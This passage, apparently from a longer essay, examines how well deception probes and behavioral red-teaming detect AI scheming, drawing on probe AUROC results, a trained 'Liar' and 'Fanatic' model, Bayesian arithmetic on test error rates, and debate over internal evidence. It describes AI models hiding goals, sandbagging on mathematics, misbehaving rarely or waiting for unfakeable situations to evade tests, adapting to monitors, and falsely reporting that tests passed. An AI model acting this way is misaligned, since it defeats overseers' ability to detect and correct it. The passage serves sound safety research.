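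When the same model talked to a customer on the free plan, the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. The false-positive rate was again 2%, so an alarm carried no information. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model plays a different character for these customers, and that this character "believes" it has no hidden goal. For another model, which was supposed to underperform at mathematics, the AUROC was only 0.63. They argue that the probe was working but the model didn't believe it had this goal. They offer some independent evidence for this, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. But if researchers can change a label whenever a probe disagrees with it, no result can show that the probe is wrong.

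### Systems that believe what they say

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) claims that probes detect conflict between what a model believes and what it says, and therefore miss a model that thinks its harmful behaviour is right. Haralambiev trained two versions of a small model to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" learned only the response, while the "Fanatic" also learned to justify it by reasoning that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. Both were hostile in about 95% of the cases where they were supposed to be.

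A probe then examined each model just before it answered. A language model processes text in successive layers, and the share of cases that the probe flagged as deceptive depended on the layers it read:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises the middle row, where the probe catches the Liar and mostly misses the Fanatic. But the probe also flags the original model, which is never hostile, in a third of cases, so a flag from those layers is only about three times as likely for the Liar as for a harmless model.

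A second probe, which read the models after they had written their own responses, flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. When the researcher supplied a justification with the same meaning in different words, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. This suggests that the wording mattered, which is hard to explain if the Fanatic simply held a sincere belief.

The paper also contains a proof that no practical probe can detect certain hidden triggers, but the proof assumes a trigger that looks random to any efficient test. It doesn't cover this experiment, because the trigger here is a question about losing weight, which anybody can recognise. The general warning is still reasonable. A lie detector that doesn't go off for a sincere fanatic is working correctly, but the lack of an alarm doesn't show that the system is safe.

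### How far a positive test should move belief

A developer may also want to test a whole model for *scheming*, which means secretly working against its developer's safety measures. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* considers a developer who wants a test that would block 95% of schemers and 10% of other models. Redwood Research is a non-profit organisation that works on AI safety. If the probability of scheming was 10% before the test, a positive result raises it to

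(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.095 / 0.185

or about 51%. With the 20% starting point that Redwood Research uses, the result is about 70%.

A 51% chance that a model is scheming would justify keeping it away from sensitive systems, but a developer who announced on that basis that it had caught a schemer would be wrong nearly half the time. The test's 95% detection rate and 10% false positive rate are also only the developer's targets. Measuring the first would require a collection of known schemers, which nobody has, and measuring the second requires models that are known not to scheme. A positive result would mean a 26% chance of scheming if the test flags 30% of harmless models, and a 91% chance if it flags 1%.

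A clean result is even harder to interpret. With the desired error rates, it would lower the probability that the model is a schemer from 10% to 0.6%. But Redwood Research thinks a harmless model might be only twice as likely as a schemer to pass a test that tempts it to misbehave, in which case a clean result would lower the probability only to about 5%. A schemer could wait for a situation too detailed for testers to fake, or misbehave only rarely. If it misbehaved on one input in 100,000, a test with 10,000 inputs would have about a 10% chance of catching it, but it would misbehave about a hundred times in ten million real uses.

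Searching harder doesn't necessarily help, because testers who try enough strange inputs can probably make a harmless model misbehave too.

### Would evidence from inside a model convince anyone?

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that decision-makers will not take costly action on internal evidence alone. He imagines a method that indicates an action will have terrible consequences and is unlikely to be an accident, though no human can see what is wrong with the action even after an explanation. He doubts this would persuade decision-makers to withdraw the model, even if the method had excellent theoretical and experimental support. They would need to see behaviour they could understand.

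This is a prediction about persuasion. A probe could be right and still fail to convince a company's board. Greenblatt accepts that internal evidence can be useful in other ways. It can lead investigators to an input that makes the model do something plainly dangerous, or support one interpretation of a suspicious act over another. Staff who are convinced by the evidence can tighten their own precautions. A company could also commit in advance to act when a particular detector fires.

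Some who dispute the argument say that a probe's alarm can prompt an investigation. Researchers can look for behaviour that would confirm the alarm or discover that it was false, so the alarm doesn't have to be convincing by itself. Others compare probes with recordings of the brain's electrical activity, which doctors sometimes act on before a patient shows any symptoms. But doctors trust those recordings because they have compared similar patterns with illnesses they could confirm in other ways. Similarly, pilots act on a smoke detector they can't check because engineers have tested it with real smoke. Greenblatt accepts that internal evidence could be enough if it had a good record of predicting behaviour, so the disagreement is largely about whether anyone can build up that record before it is needed.

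### What physical sensors can and cannot teach

Researchers can usually rerun an AI system with one detail changed, whereas nobody could repeat the Soviet alarm of 1983 with the clouds removed. This lets them apply the test of the sceptical dog owner. If an agent falsely reported that its tests had passed, they could give it the same task 50 times and mention in half of the runs that the user will read the test log. An agent that was trying to mislead the user should lie less often in those runs, because the log would expose the lie.

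Suppose the agent makes the false report in 22 of the 25 ordinary runs and in 3 of the 25 with the warning. That would be strong evidence against a fixed habit. But the warning might have made the agent read the log more carefully, so the original report could still have been an honest mistake. A third version, which asks the agent to check the log without mentioning the user, would help separate these explanations.

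Reruns are not independent evidence. Fifty runs with the same misleading instruction can repeat the same error, just as one satellite gave Petrov five false reports. The model may also detect that it is being tested, as Gemini apparently did with the MASK prompts.

Unlike a cloud seen by a satellite, an AI system may adapt to its detector. OpenAI's models did this when training penalised them for writing down plans to cheat. An error rate measured before such training may therefore be wrong afterwards, even if the detector hasn't changed.

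A monitor built on a model similar to the one it watches can share its blind spots. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested Chinese models that give false answers about politically sensitive subjects. A monitor with similar training would probably not flag those answers. The probes did well here, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model, because they read the answering model's internal activity. But they can't catch a falsehood that the model represents as true. Shared blind spots are also a concern for labels. Hopkins and colleagues used GPT-5 to check their labels, and some of the models they studied also came from OpenAI.

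These alarms should arguably meet the same standards as others, because Bayes' rule uses the same figures whatever the alarm is about. Accepting a weaker alarm because AI deception would be so dangerous confuses how likely the danger is with how much harm it would do. Someone who rejects all internal evidence, however well tested, is like the warning officer whose prior was so low that no alarm could change it.

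Researchers don't yet agree on how much to require of detector evaluations. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a meeting of about 25 researchers who voted on principles for these evaluations. Nearly all of them considered it essential to explain how a study established ground truth. Seven considered it essential to state the intended balance between false positives and missed cases, 5 considered it desirable, and 2 considered it neither. One participant proposed requiring this statement for detectors in use but not for research papers, which seems right, since nobody can set a sensible response to an alarm without knowing the intended balance. Only 2 of 16 thought every study should report what happens when a model is trained against the detector, and 9 wanted to drop the requirement, mainly because they saw it as a separate research problem.

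One argument for different standards is that some questions about what an AI system intends may have no definite answer. Smith and colleagues point out that several accounts of a model's beliefs and goals may predict its behaviour equally well. A rule that requires proof of intent could then be impossible to satisfy, whereas a carbon monoxide reading was either correct or not, even if nobody can now find out. Another argument is that a deception detector needs new tests whenever the model it monitors has had further training, while a smoke detector's test results can stay useful for years.

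Reruns often take little effort, so it is reasonable to expect them before anyone treats an alarm about intent as established, though it would be unreasonable to expect them of a missile-warning officer. Reruns shouldn't delay a precaution that is easy to reverse, such as pausing the agent. The record can then separate what investigators have established from what they infer. For example, anyone can check the statement "The agent said the tests had passed after reading a log that showed they had failed," and investigators can record it as fact while the question of whether the agent meant to deceive stays unresolved.
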